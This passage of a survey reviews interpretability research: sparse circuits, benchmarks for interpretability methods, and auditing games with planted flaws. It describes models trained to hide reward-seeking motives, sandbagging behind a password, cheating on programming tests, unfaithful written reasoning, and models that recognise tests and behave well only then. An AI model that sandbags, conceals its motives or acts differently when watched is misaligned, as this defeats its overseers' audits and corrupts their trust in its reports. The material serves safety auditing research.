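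They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that achieved a loss of 0.15, which means it typically gave the right answer a probability of about 86%. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

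The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The task uses 9 of the components' 41 connections to the rest of the network. The other 32 presumably matter in other situations, so the circuit only partly explains what its components do.

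Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would make a mistake on long lists, because a longer list dilutes the average, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This successful prediction is stronger evidence of understanding than a faithfulness score, because it concerns inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

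At a fixed total size, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Increasing the total number of weights improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. GPT-3 has thousands of times as many. Gao and colleagues describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and do not expect them ever to match frontier models.

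They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two to match at every layer, with small networks translating between their activations. The results are preliminary. If the method works at scale, it would matter more for the coverage gap than the sparse models themselves, because it could apply to models that people use.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up study, reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. It also reports that a large fraction of all the weights can be explained if the zeros are counted. This second claim is much weaker than it sounds, because in a model where one weight in a thousand is not zero, 99.9% of the weights would count as explained before anyone had looked at the rest.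 The share of non-zero weights is more informative, but it describes small models built for the purpose. No comparable figure seems to exist for the circuits of a frontier model.

### One token at a time

All these methods explain very short pieces of behaviour. The task in GPT-2 small ends with one name, and an attribution graph covers one output token. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats each token a model writes as a separate choice from its vocabulary, and uses that choice as its basic unit. By contrast, current agents work on tasks that take people hours, and may write many thousands of tokens while they search, run programs and correct their mistakes.

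Explaining a long run token by token would take so much labour that it is impractical for people. Lindsey and colleagues say that the overall picture in a graph usually becomes clear within one to two hours, when the method works. At one graph per token, a run of 10,000 tokens would take 10,000 to 20,000 hours, or five to ten years of full-time work. AI systems could do much of this reading, and most tokens in a long run are routine. But someone would first have to find the tokens that matter, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* lists this among the method's failures, because it is often unclear which token to trace when reasoning extends over sentences or paragraphs.

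Long runs also make each graph larger. The researchers had not applied their method to prompts of more than about 100 tokens. Haiku averages 235 active features per token, so a prompt of that length has about 23,500. A context of 10,000 tokens would have 100 times as many features and about 10,000 times as many pairs that could be connected. Longer chains of internal steps are also harder to trace, because the method loses information at every step.

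Small errors in a replacement model would also accumulate. If it chose the same token as the original 99% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would reproduce a 100-token answer exactly in 37% of cases and a 1,000-token answer in 0.004%. These figures exaggerate the problem, since many token substitutions would leave the meaning unchanged. But in an agent's run, one different command can change everything that follows.

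Some newer methods trace longer stretches of text. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, introduces FlashTrace, which analyses a whole span of tokens at once and cuts the computation from hours to seconds. It also traces influence back through the model's written reasoning, where older tools tended to stop. The tradeoff is that FlashTrace identifies only which parts of the input mattered for an answer, not the circuit that used them to produce it.

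Circuit studies could cover long runs with less work if the same mechanisms kept recurring, because researchers would have to explain each one only once. Ameisen and colleagues tested a very simple case by writing twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looking for a feature active in all of them. They found none, and features became more specialised as the transcoder grew. The model may still have a common mechanism that the transcoder splits into pieces, but with current tools an explanation of one "during" does not reliably apply to another.

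Reading an agent's written reasoning partly avoids the problem, because it doesn't require tracing a circuit, but that reasoning is not always an accurate record. In one case that Lindsey and colleagues traced, Haiku started from a target answer and worked backwards to invent an intermediate result that would lead to it, while its written steps looked like an ordinary calculation.

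## Benchmarks with fixed tasks or known answers

Barez, Wu and colleagues warn in their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the gap between what models do and what people understand about how they do it may widen as models grow. To measure whether it has widened, researchers would need a benchmark for interpretability methods that stayed the same for years. Several benchmarks now exist, but even the oldest are recent, and most have changed. They mostly test whether a method works or is useful, so their results bear mainly on the adequacy gap.

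### What a yardstick of progress needs

The task, including the model, prompts and scoring rule, has to stay fixed. Otherwise a higher score in a later study might only reflect an easier test, which could happen when comparing faithfulness scores from different circuit studies.

A benchmark also needs a right answer that is known independently of the method being tested. If a researcher labels a latent "legal language", no list of the model's true features exists to check the label against. Benchmark designers get around this by building a known answer into a network or by testing a consequence that anyone can check, such as whether a probe detects harmful requests.

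Comparing a method's score with a simple baseline shows whether the method improves on it. If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds 90% of harmful requests and a search for suspicious words finds 92%, the SAE offers no improvement on that task.

Finally, researchers have to keep using the benchmark for several years. One round of results can show which of today's methods is best, but to measure a trend, they must score old and new methods on the same version.

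The field has not agreed on standards like these. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and useful for prediction, and none passes all three. SAEs fail outright on reproducibility, while probes pass. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for guidelines that researchers would develop by continuously reviewing one another's work. Barez and colleagues propose a five-dimension evaluation framework.

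### Networks whose algorithm is known

Tracr, a tool that Lindner, Kramár and colleagues presented in 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. For example, a program that computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x" becomes a small network in which an MLP layer marks each "x" and an attention head averages the marks. A researcher can then run a circuit-finding method on the network and compare the result with the program. Tracr's weakness is that compiled weights are very different from trained ones. Each part does one job, without the redundancy that made the circuit in GPT-2 small so hard to identify.

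InterpBench (2024) is a set of small transformers that are more realistic than compiled ones because they were trained, though in a way that forces chosen components to carry out the steps of a known algorithm. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report how well several methods rank the connections in these networks. A score of 1 would mean that every connection in the planted circuit ranks above every connection outside it. The methods scored between 0.71 and 0.81, compared with 0.44 for a random ranking. They find much of the planted circuit but still make many mistakes, even though these networks are far simpler than any commercial model.

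A similar test exists for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses SynthSAEBench-16k, which generates artificial activations by adding up the directions of features from a known list of 16,384. Some features are far more common than others, and many belong to trees in which a feature can be active only when its parent is. After training an SAE on these activations, a researcher can count how many of its latents match a feature on the list, which nobody can do for a language model. But the generator represents every feature as a direction. If features in real models lie on curves, as some evidence suggests, an SAE could do well on this benchmark and still misrepresent them.

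### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in April 2025, is the closest thing circuit research has to a common test. Its circuit track has four tasks: the sentences about Mary and John, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and grade-school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Entrants submit circuits to a public leaderboard, which scores them on prompts the entrants cannot see.

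MIB measures faithfulness by activation patching. Every original prompt comes with one altered prompt, which supplies the activations for everything outside the circuit. The faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is how much higher the model rates the original prompt's answer than the altered prompt's answer, and m(∅) is that difference when the circuit is empty. A score of 1 means that the difference is the same for the circuit as for the whole model. Entrants supply circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve of scores across these sizes and 1, so lower is better and 0 is perfect.

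In the second half of 2025, three teams entered eight circuit methods in a contest based on MIB. The organisers also list scores for older methods, which gives a rough view of progress over several years even though the benchmark was new. The oldest method in the table below, edge attribution patching (2023), uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection without patching them one by one. Two refinements, published in 2024 and 2025, average the gradient over several steps between the original and the altered prompt.

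| Task and model | Random | 2023 method | 2024 refinement | 2025 refinement | Best contest entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Mary and John, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mary and John, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Colour questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
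| Easy science, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | No entry |
| Hard science, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | No entry |

On the sentences about Mary and John, the methods have almost no room left to improve. On the science questions in the largest model, neither refinement beat the 2023 method, and the 2025 one did much worse. No entry beat the best older method by more than 0.01 on this measure, though Arad and colleagues describe the entrants' gains as notable. The empty cells do not prove that the new methods would fail, since some teams may have run out of memory or time. But no team entered a circuit for InterpBench, which still matters because it is the only part of the benchmark where the right circuit is known.

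The gains look larger on MIB's other circuit score, the area under the faithfulness curve. The best score on the Mary and John task in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 2.08 to 2.39. A circuit scores higher when its preference exceeds the whole model's, so the score is useful for finding components that improve performance but is a poor measure of how well a circuit explains the model.

A distance near zero means only that a method has found which components matter for a task. Somebody still has to work out what each one does.

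MIB's second track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a piece of information, such as the country a city is in. Researchers copy the feature the method identifies from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris. If the feature carries the country, the model's output should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language. The score is the share of prompts on which the output matches the prediction.

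For countries in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, features made of SAE latents scored 50%, slightly below the 53% for features made of the activation vector's ordinary entries, without an SAE. Distributed alignment search, the strongest existing method, learns suitable directions from labelled examples and scored 58%. The only team to enter this track adapted that method and reached 70%.

This 12-point rise within a year is the clearest improvement on any of these benchmarks, but the team found none when the target was the carried digit in an addition. The new method also passes the features through a non-linear function. Arad and colleagues note that such flexible functions can find almost any feature, even one the model does not contain, and they want more controls before anyone concludes that the features are real.

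### Whether better SAE scores mean better SAEs

Researchers have mostly measured progress on SAEs by reconstruction accuracy at a given number of active latents. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) added tests of qualities people might want in an SAE, for a total of eight metrics, and applied them to over 200 SAEs of seven designs.

One metric measures feature absorption, which happens when one concept implies another. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE can activate one latent on pigs instead of two by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig". The second latent then appears to detect mammals but fails on pigs. Another metric, unlearning, measures whether switching off the relevant latents removes a model's knowledge of dangerous biology while preserving its other knowledge. Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe that mixes two concepts, such as being a doctor and being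 male, and measures how much better the probe separates them after researchers remove the latents for gender. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents for one class, such as one profession, and measures whether only the probe for that class becomes less accurate.

These tests ranked the designs differently than reconstruction alone would have. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn a series of nested dictionaries from small to large, reconstruct activations slightly less well than their rivals, but they separated concepts best and led on five of the eight metrics. Their advantage grew with dictionary size.

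Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, audited its metrics in May 2026 and found that some were unreliable. He ran each test five times on the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed. With 50 latents removed, the average score on targeted probe perturbation was 0.094, and scores from two single runs had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be trustworthy. With 500 latents removed, scores on both this metric and spurious correlation removal fell as SAEs received more training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On synthetic data, spurious correlation removal scores correlated negatively with true quality when many latents were removed.

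Chanin concludes that nobody should use these two metrics to evaluate SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five metrics, including these two, so the evidence for that design is weaker than it appeared in 2025. The remaining evidence comes from feature absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL, the test with Paris and Tokyo.

The remaining metrics can distinguish very different SAEs, but often not similar ones. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, three times each. Only seven of 34 metrics differed between the versions by clearly more than chance would explain, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On many of the others, the best version was different in each of the three training runs. Researchers usually compare small variations like these, often from a single run, so some published improvements in SAE design are probably noise.

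### SAEs trained on random networks

One of the most common ways to judge an SAE is automated interpretability, which tests descriptions of its latents much as OpenAI tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in 2023. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether a high score shows that the SAE has found something the model learned. They trained SAEs on open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, which have no learned features to find.

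In many settings the two kinds of SAE scored about the same on both automated interpretability and reconstruction. When the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's vector, the interpretability scores fell almost to chance, so the metrics were not simply giving everything a high score.

The likely reason is that text is already sparse and structured before a network processes it. Most words are absent from most sentences, and a random network can preserve this pattern. An SAE can then learn a latent that activates on one word, and a language model can describe that latent perfectly. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained models, the latents became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, which suggests they represent more abstract concepts.

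SAEs therefore do find learned structure in trained models, but an average interpretability score can fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely reporting the same score for a random network as a baseline. The difference between trained and random networks was clear in the smallest models but narrowed in larger ones, so a rising score from small to large models would be weak evidence that researchers understand more of what the larger models have learned.

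### Steering and detection with simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs beat simpler methods at detecting concepts in text and steering a model's output. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, taken from the labels of existing SAE latents. In the detection test, a method has to recognise which texts contain a concept, and some of the texts use a related word with a different meaning. In the steering test, it has to make the model include the concept in its answer to an unrelated request.

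A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether the concept is present, whether the answer is relevant to the request, and whether it is fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. An answer rated 0 for fluency gets 0 overall, so a method can't win by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly.

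Asking the model to include the concept worked best for steering, followed by finetuning (training the model further on examples). One of the best detectors was a very simple probe, the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. SAEs were not competitive at steering or detection, even though the concepts came from the SAEs' own labels.

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replied in *Steering LLMs?* that poor labels were partly to blame for SAEs' results on AxBench. A language model had written AxBench's labels, and a latent labelled "baseball" might respond to something else. They matched latents to the tags users give posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches from latents that seemed able to influence the output. They also tuned the strength of each latent separately, whereas AxBench had used one setting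 for all of them. With these changes, SAEs came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a low-compute form of finetuning, but still did not match prompting.

The reply shows that some latents steer well and that bad labels had hidden this. It doesn't show that an SAE would have a good latent for every concept a user might name, because Jørgensen and Hansen selected the most promising latents first. Their method also needs labelled texts, which a developer could use with one of the simpler methods instead.

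Prompting's better performance is weak evidence about interpretability in general, since developers train chat models to follow instructions and a prompt gives no explanation of the network. The comparison with difference-in-means, the subtraction method, is harder to dismiss because that method also works on activations and needs far less compute than an SAE.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result in March 2025 on a task directly relevant to safety. The team trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on kinds of prompts missing from the training data. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe limited to one SAE latent failed to fit even the training data, and one with about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction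 also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had probably discarded information needed for the task.

Kantamneni and colleagues found much the same in 2025 across 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text. For each dataset, they chose the best of several ordinary probes, then repeated the choice with SAE probes added to the options. They also tried conditions in which SAEs might be expected to help, such as very few examples, wrong labels, or test texts unlike the training texts. SAE probes did best on some datasets, but adding them did not consistently improve results. SAEBench later adopted a test based on these datasets, and Chanin found this test to be the suite's most reliable metric. On the SAE that he tested repeatedly, the best single latent classified 76% of texts correctly and the best five classified 80%.

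### Discovery and detection

Defenders of SAEs reasonably reply that these tests measure the wrong use. Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. If a developer already wants to detect harmful intent, the obvious step is to collect examples and train a probe. An SAE learns its dictionary independently of the task, so it may split the concept across many latents or miss it. But nobody can train a probe for a problem they haven't thought of, and an SAE can provide candidate concepts without labels.

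DeepMind's own project supports this to some extent. The sparse probes helped the team notice misleading patterns in its training data, which it then removed. A probe with few latents is easier to inspect because someone can read the labels and see that it relies on, say, the format of the prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to find misleading patterns and bad labels, but then got similar results with simpler methods, so even this advantage is uncertain.

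Discovery is hard to benchmark. If an SAE yields ten possible unexpected concepts in a commercial model, nobody knows whether it missed a hundred others. Synthetic activations have a complete answer list, but their features have no meaning in ordinary language, so researchers cannot use them to test whether a person would recognise a discovery as important. Auditing games, in which one team hides a flaw in a model for another team to find, are more realistic.

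### A benchmark on olympiad mathematics

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf et al., 2026) argues that existing interpretability benchmarks are too controlled to reveal much about frontier models. Its competition uses open reasoning models that did well in the AI Mathematical Olympiad. Each test item has a difficult problem, a model that solves it, and a way of varying the problem. Entrants must predict whether the model will also solve most of the variations.

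One problem gives the side lengths of a triangle and asks for the length of a segment. The organisers have written a program that solves it for other side lengths, so they can generate as many variations as they need and check the model's answers. If the model solves the original but fails on most variations, it probably relied on something other than sound reasoning. The organisers plan to use 150 problems for training and 30 hidden ones for testing. Pairing each problem with at least eight models gives about 1,200 training items and 240 test items.

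In early tests on a model with 8 billion parameters, a probe on the last token of the problem reached 58% accuracy (±7.5 points), barely better than the 50% expected from random guessing. A classifier that used the model's confidence while it reasoned reached 69% (±10 points). These results suggest that the activations contain some useful information and that simple methods extract little of it.

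The task has a clear right answer, and the models are much closer to current practice than GPT-2 small. Its weakness as a test of interpretability is that entrants may also use the model's behaviour. With an hour on eight GPUs for each problem, an entrant might write variations of the problem and see whether the model solves them. That would be a sensible test of reliability, but it would not require understanding the network. Štefánik and colleagues include only one baseline based on ordinary activations, and a behavioural baseline would help show how much the model's internals add.

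### How long anyone has kept score

No published series seems to follow an interpretability score on one unchanged benchmark for more than a year.

| Benchmark | Scores over time | Why they do not form a longer series |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | None | A tool for building test networks, with no common scoreboard |
| InterpBench | Released in 2024, included in MIB in 2025 | No entries in the 2025 contest |
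| MIB | April to November 2025 | Unchanged, but only seven months |
| SAEBench | March 2025 to May 2026 | A new metric was added, and an audit rejected two old ones |
| AxBench | January 2025 to May 2026 | The later study used different concepts and tuning |
| AIMO Interpretability Challenge | First baselines in 2026 | Too new |

Capability benchmarks don't stay fixed for long either, but developers test nearly every new model on several of the same benchmarks, so the old and new tests overlap. The Epoch Capabilities Index depends on this overlap to put models from different years on one scale.

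Interpretability researchers could link their benchmarks in the same way by keeping the code of old methods and running it on each new test. MIB's scores for the 2023 method show that this is possible. The series would have to be much broader than MIB's, where four teams entered across both tracks in 2025. By comparison, Štefánik and colleagues report that more than 4,000 teams entered the 2026 AI Mathematical Olympiad competition.

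Even a long series of scores on one version of MIB would track progress only on the models in the benchmark. The largest of these, Llama 3.1 8B, scores 47 points below Claude Fable 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If methods kept improving on Llama while developers released more capable models, MIB scores would rise even if the gap at the frontier widened. To measure that gap, researchers would also need to run one unchanged method on a new frontier model every year and check whether the method's score falls.

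## Finding planted flaws and auditing released models

In auditing games, researchers look for a flaw that others have trained into a model. These games are more directly relevant to the adequacy gap than most benchmarks, because a developer about to release a model needs to know whether it has a serious flaw. Developers also audit models without planted flaws, but then they have no known flaw to check their findings against.

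### A hidden motive in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025 Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of this training. Anthropic first trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study listing 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, including one for chocolate in recipes and one against advice to see a doctor. It then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. To succeed, an auditor must discover both the odd habits and the motive behind them.

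*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the planted flaw. A team that knows the answer can't play again, so Anthropic built AI agents that could repeat the game many times. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that an agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data won 13% of the time. Single agents tended to fixate on their first hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had used this same game to develop the agents, so the agents may do worse on a new one.

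Interpretability tools and data search helped agents most in winning, but the success with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is less impressive than it seems. Agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the first SAE was essentially a complicated search engine for incriminating text. When a flaw arises by accident, the training data may contain no such text.

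### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

AuditBench has 56 models, because tests on a single model cannot show which tools work in general. All are based on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on programming tests by writing the expected answers into the code. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The more effective method also penalised confessions directly.

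The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and each condition gave it one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
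| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not need access to the model's activations. Text completion, for example, gives the model raw text to continue outside the chat format, where it may reveal what it has learned to hide as an assistant. The helper model matters because it writes many varied inputs. Without it, agents that had text completion available did not use it in two-thirds of their runs.

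How much internal access helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On the easiest group of models, trained on documents and with the weaker concealment training, the five tools that use activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger concealment training, these tools lowered it by three to four percentage points. SAEs helped little on any group. Steering for honesty did harm because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agents wasted time investigating those faults.

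In one case, an SAE did help agents find a model's bias against AI regulation. Agents that could only chat with the model found it in 1 of 16 runs. When they used SAE latents about regulation and criticism of government to guide their questions, they found it in 8. But with a helper that varied the first words of the model's answer, they found it in 15, so finding the bias did not require looking inside the model.

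Sometimes the agents had the evidence but did not understand it. On the model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE found a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. A stronger auditor might do better with the same tools, so these results partly measure Claude Haiku 4.5's ability as an auditor.

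### An opponent who wants the audit to fail

The UK government's AI Security Institute made the game harder by letting the model builders try to defeat the auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models. Two were sandbagging, or hiding abilities during tests, and performed badly unless the prompt contained a password. The builders gave the other three harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms.

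In 160 person-hours, the auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly labeled the other three as sandbagging. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models, they classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin flips.

Linear probes were more useful than reading transcripts. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks, but the double negatives also triggered them, and the auditors did not know when to trust them. A probe that had worked on ordinary text failed here because someone had deliberately changed its input.

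The most effective remedy was training on a single correct answer from the relevant test, which required no understanding of the network and restored the sandbaggers' full performance every time. It sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, which made it less useful for detection. Taylor and colleagues warn that models whose abilities are unlocked by a password may be easier to restore than models that hide their abilities in pursuit of their own goals.

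### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026 Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that describes an activation in ordinary sentences. An SAE gives a researcher a list of latents to interpret. An NLA skips this step by converting the activation to text and then reconstructing the activation from that text.

1. The activation verbalizer is a copy of the model under study. Researchers insert an activation into its prompt in place of a word's vector, and it writes an explanation of a few short paragraphs.
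2. The activation reconstructor is a second copy, cut off at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the explanation and produces a vector that should match the original activation.
3. Both copies first train on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 reads pieces of text and describes what a language model might be thinking at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.
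4. The two copies then train together. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original. The reconstructor learns from the same explanations by ordinary regression.

If h is the original activation, AV the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor, training tries to minimise

‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

SAEs also minimise this squared distance. After training on the summaries, NLAs explained about 30 to 40% of the variance in activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60 to 80%. Large SAEs explain a similar share, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scaled all activations to the same length, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

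The two copies could produce good reconstructions by inventing a private code. The researchers tested for this by shuffling the points in an explanation, paraphrasing it and translating it into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also edited explanations to see whether the model's behaviour would change. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's explanation suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words in the explanation to mouse words, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

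A second test is more convincing because the edit did not name the answer. The system prompt said even numbers would be rewarded, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers much more common. But the original behaviour was brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

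### What the explanations get wrong

NLA explanations contain many false statements about the text the model has just read. One explanation described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that did not appear in the text. Statements about the general theme were more often true than statements about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

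Researchers can check an NLA's claims about the text by reading the text, but they cannot check its claims about what the model is thinking that way. The first training stage makes this problem worse because its summaries came from a model that had to imagine another model's thoughts. An NLA would therefore probably write plausible thoughts even where it was wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, and they look for support from other methods before relying on an explanation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* notes that researchers also cannot rule out an implausible explanation as a description of the underlying computation.

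NLAs did improve results in the game with the hidden motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA won 12 to 15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents without one won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, received one with chocolate in it, and found this described in the NLA's output as a known bias of reward models. An SAE trained on the same general text had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive.

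This is an advance because it doesn't depend on finding the invented documents. But the success rate is still low, and Anthropic designed the game and made the tool. The researchers also changed the scoring rules after finding that the old ones gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model. The 12 to 15% therefore can't be compared with the 13% from 2025, which also came from a different agent with access to more information.

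The result also depended on the layer the researchers chose. The output of an NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned the motive, while the output of one two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual habits. Auditors of a new model would not know the right layer in advance. When agents could search the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, they did well without an NLA, and adding one did not help.

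NLAs are also limited by compute. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so explaining each token of a 10,000-token transcript would require generating about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider transcripts much longer than that impractical, but audits of commercial models often involve longer ones. Probes and SAEs need little enough compute to run on far more text.

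### Models that recognise a test

Audits of commercial models have used interpretability mainly to check whether a model detects that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests would pass an audit and then misbehave in use. The simplest way to check for test detection is to search the model's written reasoning for statements such as "this seems to be a test", but the model may detect a test without writing anything about it.

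Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, which describes the tests on that model, reports an early attempt to look for this inside a frontier model. The researchers used 100 invented situations that tempted the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence. Sonnet 4.5 did nothing wrong in any of them, and in over 80% it wrote that it might be in a test.

The researchers then searched the activations for directions related to being tested. They found one by comparing activations for a sentence about an AI being tested with those for a sentence about an AI having an ordinary conversation. Others came from SAE latents, including one for fake or suspicious content. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that this latent had grown stronger during training. When the researchers suppressed these directions one at a time, the model mentioned tests less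 often. Suppressing some of them also made it start misbehaving, in at most 8 to 9% of the situations.

Suppressing ten random latents produced no misbehaviour, so the effect was not just a result of disturbing the network. Part of the model's good behaviour in these tests seemed to depend on recognising that they were tests, but only part, since the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11% of the time without interference. In a different test, about financial crimes, suppressing the same directions produced no misbehaviour.

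The experiment provides much less evidence about the model's ordinary behaviour. When Anthropic used the latents to predict which answers from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 would be misaligned, the predictions were only slightly better than chance. The latents account for a small share of the variation between answers, and nobody knows what accounts for the rest. The work was still influential. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda names it first among the case studies that shaped his view of how the field should proceed.

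Models' ability to recognise tests soon began to affect what Anthropic could report. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company declined to publish full results for three families of extreme scenarios, including blackmail, because the model's outputs had often identified them as tests. Anthropic expected the model to recognise them in other cases too.

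### Audits from Opus 4.5 to Mythos 5

Anthropic continued the suppression experiments on Claude Opus 4.5 and monitored the model's features to investigate cases where it had deceived by omission. In its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried several methods as practical tools, including attribution graphs, SAE features and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. NLAs also helped with this audit.

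One investigation identified the cause of a flaw. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA explanations referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the prompt contained an obvious clue. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

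In another case, a code tool returned 492 for a sum, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict, which could have been deception. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only at the wrongly reported result, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to mislead anyone.

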